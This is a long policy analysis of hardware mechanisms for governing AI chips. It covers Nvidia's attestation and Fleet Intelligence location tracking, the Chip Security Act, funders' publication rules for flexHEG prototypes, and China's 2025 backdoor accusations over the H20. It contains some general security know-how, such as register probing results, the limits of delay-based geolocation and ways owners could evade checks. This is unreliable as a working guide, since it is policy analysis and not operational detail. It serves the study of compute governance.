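Because the verifier is open, customers can see which checks it makes and change them. They could, for example, save each list of reference values and look for unexplained changes in the next one. But the standard verifier still needs Nvidia's servers. Nvidia could make a single GPU fail the check by revoking its certificate. Nvidia can presumably also see which GPU is being checked, and when, because the verifier sends a query about each certificate. An American cloud customer may not mind this, but a rival state that used attestation to show compliance with a treaty would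 depend on an American company to confirm every chip.

The GPU System Processor, which Petrie and Aarne hoped Nvidia would open, sets up the GPU and manages its resources. Its firmware usually comes in the same package as the driver, so Nvidia can replace it with each driver release. An auditor can use a matching hash to confirm that the GPU is running the file Nvidia released, but not to learn what the file does.

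Nvidia's account of the boot code is scattered across several sources. An Nvidia engineer's answer on a developer forum gives the order in which the GPU's processors check each other. Nvidia staff said in a talk that one of these processors, the Foundation Security Processor, performs attestation, while Nvidia's patents describe another, SEC2, doing so. Gu and colleagues think the discrepancy does not affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted area, and suspect that Nvidia moved the job from one to the other. The discrepancy would matter to an auditor who had to decide which code to request.

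Outsiders know least about key provisioning. The published certificates show that Nvidia recognises a key as belonging to one of its GPUs, but they can't show that no copy of the key exists outside the GPU, so customers have to take that on trust.

### What outside researchers have reconstructed

Earlier research on Nvidia's confidential computing had started to focus on making it faster. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether it was secure. They added logging to the open kernel modules to see which of the GPU's processors the driver communicated with, and loaded modified libraries to observe the closed software from the outside. They then compared their observations with Nvidia's patents.

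They identified 44 keys that protect the traffic between the main processor and the GPU, and worked out what each one is for. Of these, 32 belong to the eight "copy engines", which move data in and out of the GPU's protected memory. Each engine has four keys, because it uses separate keys for each direction and for ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel. The other 12 protect commands, error messages and the erasing of memory.

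They also tested the barrier that is supposed to keep the server's administrator out of the GPU. An administrator normally controls a GPU through its registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status information, but most of these should be inaccessible in confidential mode. The team read the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, first in ordinary mode and then in confidential mode. Each pass took about 4.2 million reads.

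In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, and 1,042 fields, or about 0.02%, still gave a value. The barrier clearly has some effect, but a zero could mean either that a register is protected or that nothing is there. Nvidia has not published what the remaining 1,042 fields do. It says administrators need a few registers to manage the GPU. Gu and colleagues asked the company what these registers are for and why they have to stay readable.

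Their tests also found weaknesses in how the system protects some of the information passing between the main processor and the GPU, and they reported them all to Nvidia's security team. They examined six routes that data can take, but could not judge the sixth, which belongs to CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. Much of CUDA is closed, so they could only offer an informed guess about how it works. This is a large gap because CUDA handles the user's own data and programs, including AI model weights.

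The team tested a single H100 because the setup did not yet support confidential computing across several GPUs. Frontier training needs thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes encrypted links between GPUs on the newer Blackwell generation, so the feature now exists, but the H100 experiments did not measure how well it works.

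Outsiders have examined the main processors more closely. Google's security teams published a review of AMD's secure processor in 2022 and a review of Intel's technology in 2023. Gu and colleagues cite both, along with ten academic papers on the security of the two systems. A big cloud company such as Google has the skill to do such a review and a commercial reason to want one. Nvidia could invite the same kind of review without publishing its firmware, although a rival state would have to trust the reviewers.

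### Fleet Intelligence

Attestation can show which GPU is responding, but export officials also want to know where it is. In 2024, IAPS suggested that a chip's location could be checked by measuring the delay in its responses. By December 2025, Nvidia had built its own location software. The technology news site Wccftech reported a statement from Nvidia that it had already demonstrated the software privately and would offer it to customers who opted in. The software would indicate the country in which a chip was operating.

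In its own announcement, Nvidia presented its Fleet Intelligence software mainly as a service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. Customers could use it to find failing parts, keep software settings consistent and see how busy their machines were. Nvidia stressed that the service was optional and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. Chinese regulators had questioned the company about such features earlier that year. The service became generally available in May 2026 at no charge, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

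Fleet Intelligence is partly open source. Its "agent", a small program on the customer's server, collects data about the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia. Nvidia says it released the agent as open source so that people can audit it, and the published package carries the Apache 2.0 licence. Nvidia chose the same licence for a command-line program that customers use to query the service, and published the list of requests the service accepts. The service runs in Nvidia's cloud and is closed. Customers can read what their servers send and view the results on a dashboard, but they can't see how the service produces those results.

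The open part also relies on a closed component. Nvidia's developer blog lists its Data Center GPU Manager, which the agent builds on, among the company's open-source products, but the instructions in Nvidia's *DEB Installation* require a version whose package name ends in "proprietary". An auditor can follow the data from the agent onwards, but would have to trust some of the readings.

Nvidia has disclosed the least about its location method. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the method combines data from the server with communication delays, which sounds similar to what IAPS proposed. Searches found no Nvidia document that explains how the company calculates a location from a delay, where its measuring servers are or how often the result is wrong.

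There is at least an outside estimate of accuracy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles is about 32 kilometres, which a signal in optical fibre covers in

32 ÷ 200 = 0.16 milliseconds.

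To locate a chip precisely, a delay-based check would need a measuring server close by and almost no unexplained delay on the line. In IAPS's example from Tokyo to Osaka, the calculated maximum distance was more than twice the real distance. A check with errors this large could still help distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but it would not always distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the water.

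A report from the agent also proves less if the GPU is older. According to Nvidia's installation notes, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips, and only on machines that are not in confidential-computing mode. Hopper GPUs can use the service, but without attestation. They include the H100 and the H200, two of the chips that governance researchers have worked with most. On a Hopper machine, the service receives readings from software that the owner controls, and the GPU does not sign them. An honest company can still use these readings to find faulty hardware, but they are weak evidence of whether an owner has smuggled chips.

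A smuggler would not install the agent, so Fleet Intelligence can work only if Nvidia or an export official compares the GPUs that report in with the GPUs that a customer bought, and asks about the missing ones. The sales records and follow-up visits are as important as the software. Whoever follows up must also account for data centres with no outside connection, where GPUs may fail to report for legitimate reasons.

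Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses a similar technique to track its own AI chips across its data centres and protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet designs the chips and runs the data centres, so it can track them without a customer's cooperation. It also has less reason to publish how the tracking works, since there is no outside owner to reassure.

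### From option to requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool would let these providers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia said it would also keep visiting customers' sites to check that products were still where they should be.

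Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a serious test of the software, but not a large share of Nvidia's chips. Its cloud service alone has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to the company's developer blog.

The requirement as announced applies only to neoclouds, so a company that buys GPUs for its own use would not have to install anything. Voltgrid News, following a Reuters report, noted that Nvidia had given no start date. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expected the wider compliance programme to matter especially to Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia may be able to enforce the requirement through its business relationships. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware had reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that cloud providers in the region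 would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

The service that was optional in 2025 will therefore become compulsory for neoclouds. Nvidia can still say, consistent with its earlier assurance, that it has added no tracking hardware to the chip. But customers who were reassured by that may have cared more about being able to refuse the service.

### The Chip Security Act, in public and in private

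Congress had been considering a legal requirement since 2025. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that year that the technology for tracking chips after their sale was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. The independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed with him. Foster wanted regulators to write rules for checking that chips are where their export licences allow them to be and for stopping unlicensed chips from starting up.

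The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored, would require location verification for advanced AI chips under export controls. Chipmakers would have to report possible diversion to forbidden buyers, and the Commerce Department would study further methods. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the draft excludes consumer hardware and puts off more invasive features, such as slowing chips down, until after a study. The bill would also forbid features that disable a chip without due process. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed it by April 2026, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported that in November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill.

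Chipmakers mostly opposed the Chip Security Act through their trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents Nvidia and AMD among others. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026), SIA president John Neuffer said that members were committed to export controls but could not support blanket mandates for on-chip mechanisms that he called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". He also warned that rushing such features into law could damage the world's trust in American chips.

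In an interview with MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had taken a different position in private, telling him that the company could meet the bill's technical requirements. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said "they never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

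This is the recollection of one sponsor of the bill, but some of Nvidia's public behaviour is consistent with it. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying earlier that location verification in software was "technically feasible to develop". When Neuffer called the mechanisms new and untested, Nvidia had for about three months been offering customers a tool that could identify the country a chip was in.

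The two positions may be less contradictory than they look. Neuffer was speaking for a whole industry about on-chip features that the law would impose on everyone. Nvidia's tool is software that customers choose to install. Locating a cooperative customer's GPUs is much easier than locating those of a smuggler who has weeks to tamper with the server. Foster's account does not make clear which case Nvidia's representatives had in mind.

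The bill, as MIT Technology Review described it in November, is harder to call "infeasible". A company could comply through inspections of data centres, written assurances or signals that a GPU sends when it comes online. The first two need no new technology. The magazine described the signals as the hardest option to get around, and CSET had found in September that they would be the most cost-effective.

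Calling such a system "untested" was fairer, since nobody had shown publicly how one performs across many countries against people trying to fool it. The Center for AI Safety called this objection circular, because trade associations wanted proof at a global scale before any law but opposed the deployment that would provide it. Nvidia could now provide much of this proof. If it published how often Fleet Intelligence reports the wrong country for a GPU, Congress could judge the bill on evidence from more than 100,000 chips.

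Some companies disagreed with the trade association. NBC News reported in June 2026 on a letter of support from a group of firms that included GeoComply, which sells location checks and would presumably gain customers from the law. Commercial interest is therefore a reason for caution about both sides' positions.

Nvidia also changed its account of how much smuggling there was. In October, MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent it. Nvidia did not answer directly but sent a statement saying that governments and media had found only insignificant diversion, "a drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already had. A few weeks later, Nvidia introduced the same tool in a press release as technology to combat smuggling. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that on 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the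 Senate Banking Committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the export rules.

Foster now wants to return to the second half of his 2025 plan. He intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to present this licence before it could connect. The bill resembles the licensing that RAND, CNAS and Petrie described in 2024. It would also require much more help from Nvidia than a location check does, because the licence check would have to go into firmware that Nvidia signs.

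### Trade secrets, attackers and customers

A vendor may have good reasons to keep some of this closed, most obviously to protect trade secrets. The firmware of the GPU System Processor manages the whole chip, and a competitor could learn a lot from its source code about how Nvidia gets its performance. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the code that starts the chip and proves its identity, because every secure chip needs something similar and the code of Caliptra, which Nvidia agreed to integrate, is already public. Nvidia has also described parts of its own design in patents, which Gu and colleagues found more detailed than the company's white papers but hard to interpret because of the legal language. A competitor also seems unlikely to learn much from a list of what 1,042 readable registers do.

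Nvidia might also worry that publishing its code would help attackers. This concern is strongest for the permanent boot code, because Nvidia can't repair a flaw there after selling the chip. Firmware that arrives with each driver release is easier to fix, so letting more people read it would probably do more good than harm. Gu and colleagues found weaknesses even though the source code was closed, and a state could assign many more people to the search. A regulator who expects sophisticated physical attacks would need a secure enclosure whether or not the code is open.

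Secrecy is easier to justify for the location method than for most of the firmware, because an owner who knows where the measuring servers are can fool the method more easily. But Nvidia could hide the servers' positions and still publish the general method, its error rates and the rule for deciding that a GPU is in the wrong place. Customers have a particular interest in that rule, since a false alarm could lead to an export investigation.

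Companies cite customer trust as a reason both to be open and to oppose tracking. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that firms may have commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look like an extension of the American government. Neuffer gave a similar warning about global trust. Nvidia tried to address this worry by publishing the agent's source code, which lets customers inspect most of what leaves their servers through Fleet Intelligence. But its assurance that there are no kill switches or back doors is about the GPU itself, and customers can't read the GPU's circuits or firmware. A foreign buyer worried about American government involvement would learn far more from the firmware's source code than from the agent's.

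## 2024 to 2026: publication rules, stated reasons and the reaction in China

Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep its firmware closed. Researchers are in nearly the opposite position, because publishing is what they normally do. A think tank puts its reports online and an academic posts her papers, often without anyone deciding that openness would be good for the project. A free download is therefore weak evidence of a strategy. Four tests give better evidence that openness was deliberate:

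1. The publisher gave a reason why this work in particular should be public.
2. A grant condition, contract or policy required publication.
3. Someone considered withholding part of the work.
4. The publisher had something sensitive to withhold.

No single test is enough. Many research funders require open access to everything they pay for, so a publication rule is evidence of a strategy for AI chips only if someone adapted it to those chips. A group that has built nothing can offer excellent reasons for openness without giving anything up, which is why the fourth test matters so much for the early reports.

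### What the funders required

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) for flexHEG prototype grants contained the clearest publication rule. By default, grantees would have "an obligation to release all intellectual property open-source, open-access (CC-BY)", with software under the permissive MIT and Apache 2 licences. CC-BY lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its author. The fund allowed exceptions, for example for tamper-evident components, "whose effectiveness might be harmed by open-sourcing".

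The fund meets the first three tests. It gave the same reason as the interim report, that every party has to be able to trust the mechanism. It wrote a rule, and somebody evidently thought about which part might be safer closed. The exception for tamper-evident parts is better evidence of that thought than the rule is, because it is unlikely to have come from a standard grant form. Open licensing is a common condition of charitable grants, and the fund warned charities outside the US, UK, Canada and Australia that they might face stricter open-source commitments because of American charity law, which is unrelated to chips.

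The exception is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the call, where the fund said the finished mechanism would be "fully open source" so that outsiders could audit it. A mechanism with a secret enclosure would not be fully open source, although auditors could still see the enclosure's design under a confidentiality agreement.

As one example of what a grantee might deliver, the fund described a prototype with a video of it working, an account of how the team built it, and all the software, firmware, circuit diagrams and gateware (the files that configure an FPGA). Deliverables like these would fill the row for code and chip design files, which is blank for most of the prototypes described so far.

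The Survival and Flourishing Fund later announced $4.1 million in recommended grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was to provide $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million, and Blake Borgeson the rest.

| Recipient | Recommended grant |
|---|---|
| Earendil, two projects | $1,342,000 |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
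| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

About three-quarters of the money went to three companies: Earendil, Amodo Design and TamperSec. The list describes every grant as general support, in Earendil's case for two named projects. It does not record which grantees accepted the open-source default. TamperSec makes enclosures, so it is the most obvious candidate for the exception.

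The fund wanted prototypes within 12 months, by roughly the end of 2025. Few of the design files are easy to find. Some grantees may not have finished, and others may have negotiated an exception or released their files with little publicity. A publication default is also easier to enforce when a grant pays for a defined object than when it supports a company in general.

Longview Philanthropy, a second funder, treated openness as one option among several. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* (2025) offered between $2 million and $10 million in total, with applications due by 6 June 2025. For a location check, Longview hoped to fund either an open-source version that others could build on or an organisation that could run the check as a service. The service would resemble Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, where the customer sees the result but not the method.

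Longview linked to an early prototype of a delay-based location check and listed its weaknesses. The prototype relied on the server's main processor instead of a signature from the Nvidia chip, and nobody had yet assessed how well it would resist an owner who extracted its key or added delay. Listing these problems helps both applicants and attackers, but attackers gain little as long as the prototype isn't protecting anything.

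The second test is harder to apply to the institutes. ARIA commissioned the three flexHEG reports of 2025, but their being online doesn't show whether it required publication, permitted it or left the choice to the writers. RAND, CNAS and IAPS work largely by influencing policy, so they had good reason to publish reports like these with or without a rule. A contract clause about security review, or a record that someone removed a passage before release, would be stronger evidence.

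### The case for a public research programme

Ammann and Dalrymple argued more fully for planned openness in their proposal for the Institute for Progress, or IFP. They want a three-year programme costing about $30 million, roughly seven times as much as the flexHEG grants. It could follow the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency, and have several teams compete on different approaches. Or it could be a "focused research organization", a single team that works towards fixed milestones and then closes.

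The team would first build a prototype that works in realistic conditions, then work more closely with chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers on practical matters such as energy use and maintenance. Companies would make the final products themselves "to open specifications".

Ammann and Dalrymple argue that a larger community will find more of the flaws, citing decades of experience in cybersecurity. They also argue that people come to trust a design they can examine, test and contribute to, and that independent researchers need to be able to confirm that it has no back doors. They consider this vital to the technology's wide adoption. The proposal therefore passes the first test easily, but it can't yet pass the fourth because it is still a plan.

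Their argument for public funding also supports openness. They think no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to build the mechanism in time, partly because the benefits, such as public safety, would go to everyone. If the government paid for the work and one company kept the results, that company would get a subsidy and its competitors would have to repeat the work.

They compare the mechanism to the odometer, which let honest sellers prove how far a used car had travelled. The comparison illustrates the value of verification well, but it is slightly awkward as a case for openness, because hardly any car buyer has read an odometer's blueprints. Buyers rely on the manufacturer's reputation and on laws against winding the numbers back, which work because buyer and seller are usually subject to the same courts. An American cloud customer is in a similar position with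 Nvidia, but two rival states are not.

Publishing a design does not ensure that anyone will read it. Few people can review a chip layout or a tamper sensor, and they are expensive to hire. This is a reason to pay reviewers, which a $30 million programme could do.

 

The handover to companies is a more serious difficulty. An open specification doesn't oblige any firm to publish its circuits, so the openness could end just as the chips become important. A DARPA-style programme wouldn't guarantee openness either, since DARPA also funds classified work.

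IFP's proposal makes no exception for the enclosure, one of its four main components. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was paying for the same kind of device, thought an exception might be needed.

### Flaws, testers and enclosures

The arguments for restriction mostly concern particular items: newly found flaws, the work of hired attackers, and the enclosure.

Longview especially wanted testers to look for hardware flaws that nobody can patch after manufacture. These flaws are the strongest reason to delay publication, because publishing one shows every owner a way around the mechanism, and the manufacturer can fix it only in the next generation of chips. Petrie's bug bounty would likewise have rewarded people for reporting flaws privately.

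How well a delay works depends on how long it lasts. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that somebody else finds the same flaw. If the manufacturer needs three months to prepare an update, the flaw stays secret for that time with probability

0.8^0.25 ≈ 95%.

If the flaw is permanent and the chips stay in use for five years, the probability is

0.8^5 ≈ 33%.

The numbers are invented, and a state with thousands of engineers would probably do better than 20%. But they illustrate why a short delay for a repairable flaw is much easier to defend than years of silence about a permanent one. Silence also harms anyone who still relies on the chips. A regulator who knows about the flaw can send inspectors instead, but a treaty partner will go on trusting the attestation until someone discloses the problem. One compromise is to announce which chips are affected and how badly but withhold the instructions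 for exploiting the flaw, although attackers would still learn that there is something to look for.

Longview was willing to fund testing by dedicated teams, in closed competitions for vetted applicants, or in competitions open to anyone. A closed competition limits who learns about a flaw and can give good testers the time and equipment they need, which matters when one of the targets is an expensive data-centre chip. An open competition, like the public prize that CNAS proposed, reaches people the organisers would not have thought to invite.

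Whether the open competition gives more convincing results than a closed team depends on who enters. If nobody claims the prize, the chip may be secure, or the best attackers may not have taken part. With a closed team, the organisers at least know how many people tried and for how long. But Longview wanted the results to convince observers, including those without technical training, and outsiders have less reason to believe testers the sponsor chose. The organisers could meet much of this objection by publishing the rules, the budget, the hours spent and the kinds of attack tried, or by letting a sceptical government nominate some of the testers.

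The enclosure is the hardest case. The fund's exception makes sense for a seal that an attacker could open and replace with a copy, because the attacker could use the design to make the copy. Petrie and Aarne suggested leaving the strongest enclosures to governments with classified knowledge, which would hide even more from a treaty partner.

Better engineering could reduce the conflict. Longview mentions physically unclonable functions, which are random features of an object that even its manufacturer can't reproduce. If a seal contains such a pattern, an inspector can record it before shipping and compare it later. The recipe for the seal can then be public, because it doesn't help anyone reproduce a particular pattern. This is Kerckhoffs's principle again, with the pattern as the key. The seal wouldn't reveal an attacker who got through the casing without disturbing the pattern, so hiding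 the position of the sensors would still have some benefit.

That secrecy is of limited use under Longview's own threat model. Longview expects that nobody can stop a state that tampers openly, so the model focuses on adversaries who fear discovery. A little uncertainty about the sensors might be a good deterrent for them, but it would probably only delay a state that can take apart hundreds of chips.

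### The summons over the H20

All these arguments are about whether publication helps attackers. Another possible drawback appeared in the summer of 2025, when Chinese officials and state media used American proposals as evidence that Nvidia's chips were unsafe.

The chip was the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material.

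Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) contains an English translation of the regulator's statement. The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that "experts in the US AI field" had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. It did not name any expert, bill or report.

The regulator's source may have been Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), the May interview in which Bill Foster and independent experts said that Nvidia's chips already had much of the technology for tracking. Tim Fist, a co-author of the CNAS report who had moved to the Institute for Progress, was the only one of these experts whom Reuters quoted by name. But Reuters reported that stopping unlicensed chips from starting up would be more complex than locating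 them. If this was the source, the regulator added the claim that remote shutdown was mature.

The regulator could also have relied on the White House's AI Action Plan, which in late July recommended using "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The word "existing" would interest a Chinese official at least as much as anything in a think-tank report. Geopolitechs considered the American push for location checks the regulator's key reason for acting. China's Ministry of State Security had already published a general warning about back doors in foreign chips on 21 July.

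### The article that names the CNAS report

On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a much longer attack on the chip. The broker Futu carries a machine translation of it, *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), which cites *Secure, Governable Chips*, with "Governable" translated as "Controllable".

| Date in 2025 | Chinese text | American sources it cites | CNAS report named? |
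|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Statement by the Cyberspace Administration of China | Unnamed lawmakers and AI experts | No |
| 10 August | Article by Yuyuan Tantian | Bill Foster, his bill, the CNAS report | Yes |
| August | Article in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper | Bill Foster, the Chip Security Act, unnamed AI experts | No |

Yuyuan Tantian described on-chip governance as having four functions. Manufacturers could stop renewing a chip's licence, landmark servers could locate the chip from its response times, hardware could record what the chip was used for, and other controls could keep it out of large clusters. This broadly matches the proposals from 2023 and 2024. The article also repeated CNAS's finding that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia sell chips with many of the necessary features, and CNAS's idea of rewarding firms with access to export markets.

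The article departs from the research in three important ways. It says "the U.S." had systematically designed on-chip governance, although CNAS is a think tank and was making recommendations. It calls the features back doors, whereas CNAS had argued for mechanisms that work without them. And it concludes that the H20 is unsafe because of what the chip could contain, without evidence that Nvidia had put anything in it. One feature it says the chip could contain is a hidden circuit that switches it off after 500 hours. Petrie's licensed chip would stop sooner, after about a week of work, but its owner would know the terms in advance and could apply for another licence.

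The reports' wording made these distortions easier. A chip can have many of the parts needed for a licensing system without having the system itself. CNAS had also said that hardware security strong enough for hostile settings was still missing, but a reader looking for evidence of a back door can leave out that caveat and quote the rest.

The article's other complaints were unrelated to governance research. Yuyuan Tantian cited unnamed institutions that put the H20's computing power at about 20% of the H100's and its efficiency at 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, below a Chinese energy-saving standard of 0.5. It concluded that consumers could choose not to buy a chip that was neither green nor advanced nor safe.

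Other state media gave more attention to the bill. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel, accepted that "legitimate national security concerns" lay behind the Chip Security Act but warned that attackers could exploit built-in tracking. In the Global Times article *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* (roughly, "Beware! There are many ways to put back doors in chips"), Ma and Wu (2025) discussed Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

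Some of the Chinese reaction was less official than it appeared. News outlets around the world reported that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had rebuked Nvidia. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that the commentary had appeared only on the paper's WeChat account, in a chatty style meant to spread online. It interpreted the post as a pressure tactic rather than a statement from the leadership. Yuyuan Tantian's article was also a WeChat post, so its citation of CNAS doesn't establish that the regulator had read the report.

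### Nvidia's denial

On the day of the summons, Nvidia said that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control. On 5 August it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company blamed part of the suspicion on the policy debate, saying that some "pundits and policymakers" wanted kill switches in chips and that some people suspected chips already had them.

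Nvidia's main example was Clipper, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to decrypt users' communications, and outside researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia concluded that there is no such thing as a good secret back door. Yuyuan Tantian used the same example against Nvidia, arguing that after Clipper failed, the American government had learned to handle back doors quietly.

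Publishing the design of a governance mechanism would answer only part of Nvidia's objection. The company compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It accepted optional software that the user controls, but opposed permanent controls that the user can't remove. That objection would also apply to a publicly disclosed licence check.

Customers couldn't check the denial. Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications whom Ma and Wu quoted, said that most of the H20's design was secret and that important drivers and firmware were closed. This secrecy made it hard to look for back doors and impossible to rule them out quickly. In the same article, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, pointed out that Nvidia updates its drivers from time to time and that fully inspecting every update is hard.

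### What publication cost

Chinese authorities soon discouraged the use of the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that firms had received notices discouraging its use over the previous few weeks. The guidance was strongest against using the chip for government or security work. According to DW's *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境*, which covers Chinese customs refusing the more powerful H200, Beijing had effectively barred H20 sales since August.

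Nvidia had a lot to lose. China had brought in $17 billion, or 13% of its sales, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Nobody can assign a particular share of any later loss to a think-tank report, though, because there were several other reasons for China to turn the chips away:

- Asia Times noted that the summons came just after trade talks in Sweden, and two days after Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s, worth about $3.6 billion. The H20 was a useful bargaining chip.
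- Huawei was selling a competing line of AI chips, Ascend. China Daily's *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025) presented American approval of the H20 as an attempt to stop it.
- In early 2026 China refused the H200 as well, after Washington had approved its export. DW reported that the motive was unclear and could be either protecting Chinese chipmakers or gaining leverage over the United States.

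The timing also makes it unlikely that the CNAS report set off the dispute by itself, since it had been public for almost 19 months when the regulator acted. The newer developments were a bill in Congress, a White House plan and the return of the H20 to the Chinese market. All three would have been public even if CNAS had given its report only to officials.

The CNAS report probably made the accusation more persuasive. It gave Yuyuan Tantian a detailed American account of how the controls might work and a list of companies whose chips had many of the parts they would need. The harm fell mainly on Nvidia, which had not written the report, so CNAS had less reason to consider it before publishing. But a confidential version might have done more damage if it had leaked, because it would have looked like a secret plan.

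The episode also complicates the fourth test, because a general statement about products already on sale turned out to be sensitive. CNAS had no firmware, keys or sensor layouts to hide, and nothing that Yuyuan Tantian quoted would help anyone break a chip. An engineer reviewing the report for dangerous technical details would probably not have flagged the statement.

An open design would have given Nvidia a better answer to Liu, who objected to closed firmware and secret circuits. Zhou also claimed that American intelligence agencies could tamper with a product without the manufacturer's knowledge. An open design would have helped less against that claim, because detecting such tampering requires physically inspecting the chips. If Beijing mainly wanted its companies to buy from Huawei, publishing the source code would not have changed its position.
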